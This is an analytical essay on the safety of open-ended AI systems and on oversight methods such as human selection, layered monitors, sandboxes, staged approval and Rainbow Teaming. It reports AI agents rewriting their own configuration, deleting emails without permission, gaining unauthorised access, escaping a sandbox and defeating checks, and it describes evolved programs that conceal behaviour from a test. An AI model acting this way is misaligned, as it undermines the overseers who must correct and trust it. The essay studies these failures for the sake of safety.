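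Most existing systems lose only part of the protection that a fixed objective provides. POET generates new terrains, but its reward for walking never changes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine optimizes a benchmark score. The usual methods of steering and oversight still apply to those fixed parts.

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition, because they must keep producing novelty. But an output can be hard to predict without being dangerous. For example, nobody can reliably guess AlphaGo's next move, though it will certainly be a legal Go move. Unpredictability becomes a safety problem when the things a system could make or do include harmful ones, as they would for a system with general intelligence.

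Experiments can partly establish how predictable open-ended searches are. Biology gives mixed evidence. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did enormous damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies end up in similar places, designers may be able to predict at least what kind of thing will emerge. Separate runs of Digital Red Queen did converge, which is somewhat encouraging, though a search this predictable may be less open-ended.

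### From harmful discoveries to changing values

The first danger Hughes and colleagues describe is a harmful discovery. A search for new molecules could find a poison the same way it finds a medicine, even if no one is looking for poisons. The danger increases if the system can act on its discoveries immediately instead of reporting them.

Another danger is that an agent will learn goals its designers didn't intend. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people came to want food and sex for their own sake, and now use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues find this hopeful, because they think nearly everything of moral worth, including love and justice, came from people rising above the incentives that produced them. An AI built through a similar process might do the same, but its designers would be in evolution's place, and the incentives it rose above would be theirs.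 It could become more considerate than they planned, or indifferent to them.

Because goals can change during a run, Sheth and colleagues treat safety as something that can expire. They suppose that an overseer accepts an artifact if its expected harm is no more than some limit, ε. Approval fails as a guarantee if

expected harm of an earlier artifact ≤ ε, but expected harm of a later one > ε.

Both estimates use what the overseer knows at a single time, so the formula covers only an overseer who can already see that the later artifact is too risky. It doesn't cover an overseer who wrongly expects the artifact to be safe, which is a worse position to be in.

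Sheth and colleagues cite two incidents as evidence, both involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that works over long periods with access to its user's accounts. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. The first agent was doing an ordinary task, so its failure is a problem with long-running agents rather than with open-endedness. The second case is more relevant because an agent that rewrites its own instructions can gradually remove the ones meant to keep it safe.

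The effects on society are harder to study in advance. Open-ended systems might produce new things faster than institutions can respond, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a result that nobody designed. Sheth and colleagues also worry that people's values will adapt to whatever the machines produce. Hughes and colleagues want governments to be ready to change the rules quickly after a discovery. Governments that act too early will have little information, but a harmful technology may become well established if they wait. Any fast, automated research would raise the same concerns, even with fixed goals.

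Sheth and colleagues conclude that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two must worsen the third. They do not demonstrate this. The claim is plausible if oversight methods stay the same, because faster or more novel output gives overseers more work. But a better monitoring tool could make a system safer without reducing its speed or novelty.

### If people can no longer learn from it

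Hughes and colleagues point out that if a system's artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for them. They conclude that keeping people informed is necessary for the system to be useful as well as safe.

This is true by definition, but it doesn't make the system any safer. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but could never learn the principles behind them. If people ended up in the mouse's position, the system would no longer be open-ended for them, but its aircraft would still fly. A superhuman system with a better memory could still count as open-ended by its own judgement long after people could no longer follow what it was doing.

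Usefulness also depends less on human understanding than it seems to. People may want a drug that works or a computer-checked proof even if nobody understands it, so commercial pressure won't necessarily keep a system comprehensible. Understanding an artifact doesn't make it safe either. If chemists fully understood a new nerve agent, it would be easier to produce.

The argument is more useful as the basis for a warning signal. Developers could regularly measure whether studying a system's recent work still improves people's predictions, and slow the system down when it doesn't. Because the measurement would come after the confusing artifacts had appeared, it would be better suited to a system that only proposes things than to one that acts on its proposals.

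### Small chances over many artifacts

Even a very good safety check can fail over a long run. Suppose each artifact has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful and slipping past the check. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one among n artifacts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Artifacts | Average number of slips | Chance of at least one slip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
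| 5,000 | 5 | 99% |

To keep the total chance of a failure across 5,000 artifacts to 1 per cent, the chance for each one would have to be about two in a million. A developer would need roughly 1.5 million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that rate. The trials would also have to resemble future artifacts, which nobody can assume with an open-ended system.

The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If the artifacts came in 50 families of 100 closely related artifacts, the check might be right or wrong about a whole family at once. The chance of missing any harmful artifact would then be only 5 per cent, but a miss would let through all 100 in a family. The average number let through would still be five.

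The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. If overseers kept improving the check, so that the rate halved after every 1,000 artifacts, the chance of a slip would stay below 87 per cent however long the system ran. If the search instead became better at getting past the check, the rate would rise. How serious a slip is depends on what the system makes. In POET, a slip might produce a terrain that no walker can cross, but a single slip by a system that designs viruses could be irreversible.

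The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that answers millions of questions. It is more worrying for open-ended systems because they have no natural stopping point, and because a check's past success is a poorer guide to how well it will work on something new.

### When the search finds a way past the check

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to learn to move across land, so he rewarded them for average speed, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another project, a program meant to match a set of target outputs deleted the files containing them, and the scoring system then gave every program full marks.

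The story that matters most for oversight comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations. He wanted to stop them evolving to replicate faster, so he added a check:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
2. It measured how fast the mutant replicated there.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

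Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to match those in the normal environment. Some organisms then randomly performed the tasks that sped up their replication about half the time, which gave them a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

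The check removed the organisms that revealed their speed, and those that remained happened to conceal it, with no plan to deceive anyone. Any check that decides what survives can have this effect, which is a strong argument for monitoring a system in normal use as well as in separate tests. More recently, Zhang and colleagues found that some Darwin Gödel Machine agents had raised their scores by defeating a check instead of doing the work better.

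We can't tell from these stories how common such failures are, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions. In many of them, the programs satisfied a stated objective in an unwanted way, so supporters of open-ended search could cite them against fixed objectives. But dropping the objective wouldn't remove the problem, since an open-ended system still needs some rule for what to keep, and a search can exploit that rule too.

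### Do trained values survive further learning?

Overseers would have less misbehaviour to catch if a system's own values restrained it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) found that some values carry over to unfamiliar situations. They trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

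Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less optimistic. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because training that conveys reasons may work better than training on examples and still be unreliable.

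Both concern whether values carry over to new situations. In a system that keeps learning, the values also have to survive later training. A network might forget old values just as it can forget old tasks, especially if later training doesn't reward them. Researchers could test this by running the same audits on saved copies of an agent throughout a long run. Systems that don't change the language model's weights avoid this risk, but the notes, tools and instructions around the model can still change how it behaves.

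So far, safety has depended heavily on what models can't do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

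Open-ended learning is meant to remove those limits. Each new ability would weaken the main reason for confidence, so the safeguards would have to improve at least as quickly to compensate. The warning might also come late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

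### Letting people select

The simplest way to steer an open-ended search is to let people choose which artifacts it builds on, as Picbreeder did. Ecoffet and colleagues note that adding human choices to novelty search has made it more efficient, and they suggest testing whether those choices also make the results safer. People could change the incentives during a run or stop an agent that was causing harm.

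Human attention is limited, though. At five minutes each, one person would need about 417 hours to check 5,000 artifacts. Sheth and colleagues suggest oversight in layers, in which a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. If the first monitor flagged 2 per cent of the artifacts, a person could check those in a little over eight hours, but would never see a harmful artifact that the monitor had missed.

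Anthropic used a similar arrangement to search for past incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all of which the company already knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a whole set of records. Layered monitoring can therefore cover a very large number of transcripts, but this search took place after the harm had happened.

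People may also select the wrong things. Language models can learn to give persuasive but false answers when evaluators reward answers that sound right. In an open-ended search, such an answer could become the starting point for many others before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Limiting where the search can go

Another approach is to forbid parts of the search space. Sheth and colleagues propose keeping a system within a small distance of behaviour people know to be safe, limiting how much more complex each artifact can be than the last, or giving the system rules it must never break. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring success with the grid of MAP-Elites. The search would have to find good solutions in a list of wanted cells without ever finding a high-scoring solution in a list of forbidden ones. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to discover as many behaviours as possible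 without ever trying a robot that crashes into a wall.

These tests are demanding because the program has to recognise a bad solution before trying it. They also depend on people being able to list the forbidden cells, but the most worrying discoveries are ones nobody has thought of.

The distance limit has a different weakness, which depends on where people measure from. If every artifact must stay close to a fixed set of safe examples, the search will soon run out of new things to find and level off. If each artifact only has to stay close to the one before it, 100 small steps can lead a long way from the start. The second kind of limit doesn't prevent a dangerous result, but it gives overseers more time to notice where the search is heading. That may not be enough if harm appears suddenly, as when changing a single atom makes a harmless molecule toxic.

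### Keeping the system isolated

Developers can let a system explore freely in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, and restrict what it does outside. This would contain many failures, but only if the isolation works. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Neither company presented its system as an open-ended learner, but a search that looks for new behaviour would be especially likely to try any gap in the isolation.

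A system that behaves well in a simulation may also fail in the real world, where objects and people differ from the simulated ones. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing for this with two simulations, which requires few resources. For example, developers could train POET's walkers in the usual simulation, then move them to one with different physical constants. A useful system also can't be completely isolated, because people will eventually take its discoveries out of the sandbox. A sandbox would stop a system from making a dangerous molecule itself, but not from describing one in a report.

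### Approval before each increase in capability

Developers could also stop at agreed points and continue only after showing that their safeguards are good enough for the next stage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose this for the whole industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding.

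The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This suits open-ended systems well because nobody would have to predict their discoveries. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity, OpenAI's suggested measure of capability, is a worse fit. It scores how well a model predicts text. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced better coding agents without changing their language model, so the model's perplexity would have stayed the same. A limit for systems that build up tools and skills would have to be based on what the whole system can do.

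Stage-by-stage approval also requires distinct stages, which a system that learns every day doesn't obviously have. Developers could create them by saving a copy at intervals, testing it, and letting only approved copies work outside the sandbox. An approved copy would stop learning while in use, so it would be less adaptable, but people would know it was the same system they had tested. A company would also have a reason to skip the wait for approval if its rivals did, which is why OpenAI wants the rules to be shared.

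### An AI that explains instead of acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead of agents with goals of their own. It would be designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system could also block another AI system's proposed action if it estimated that the chance of harm was too high.

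A Scientist AI would remove many of the dangers that come from agents pursuing unwanted goals, and it could preserve some of the benefit of open-ended learning by continuing to produce new explanations. But discovery usually requires experiments. Progress would be slower if people chose and carried them out, but if the AI chose them and machines carried them out, the combined system would begin to resemble an agent. People could also use correct answers to cause harm, and a guard that assessed actions one at a time could still let small chances of harm add up over many actions.

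### Using open-ended search as a defence

Supporters of open-ended search reply that it can make other AI systems safer. Their main example is Rainbow Teaming, a method for finding prompts that get a language model to misbehave. Developers need many different examples of such prompts, because a model trained to resist only a few kinds of attack may remain vulnerable to the rest. As Samvelyan explains, the method adapts MAP-Elites:

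1. People choose the features of the grid, such as the type of risk and the style of attack.
2. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell for the new one.
3. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell.
4. The program gives the new prompt to the model under test.
5. A judge compares the response with the one that the cell's present prompt produced, and the program keeps the more effective prompt.

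The search can use one weakness to find another, because a prompt that gets the model to help plan a crime may need only small changes to get it to help with hacking. The same stepping-stone effect helped POET's walkers. Developers can then train the model on these prompts to make it more resistant to such attacks.

Rainbow Teaming is only partly open-ended. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which introduced the method, acknowledges that people fix the categories beforehand and that the grid's size limits the number of prompts. A grid of ten risks and ten attack styles, with one prompt per cell, would hold at most 100. The method could fill every cell and still miss a kind of attack that nobody had listed. It also takes a lot of computation and is less likely than simpler methods to find a prompt for one specific purpose. The paper suggests that these drawbacks make it less attractive to criminals.

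Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended search can strengthen defences, and suggest developing overseers that keep learning alongside the systems they monitor. These could help when checks go out of date. But an overseer that keeps changing needs oversight too, and an attacker may need only one weakness that the defenders haven't found. Rainbow Teaming tests a model that stays fixed during the search. If the model kept learning, developers would have to keep repeating the search, and each set of results would describe an earlier version of the model.
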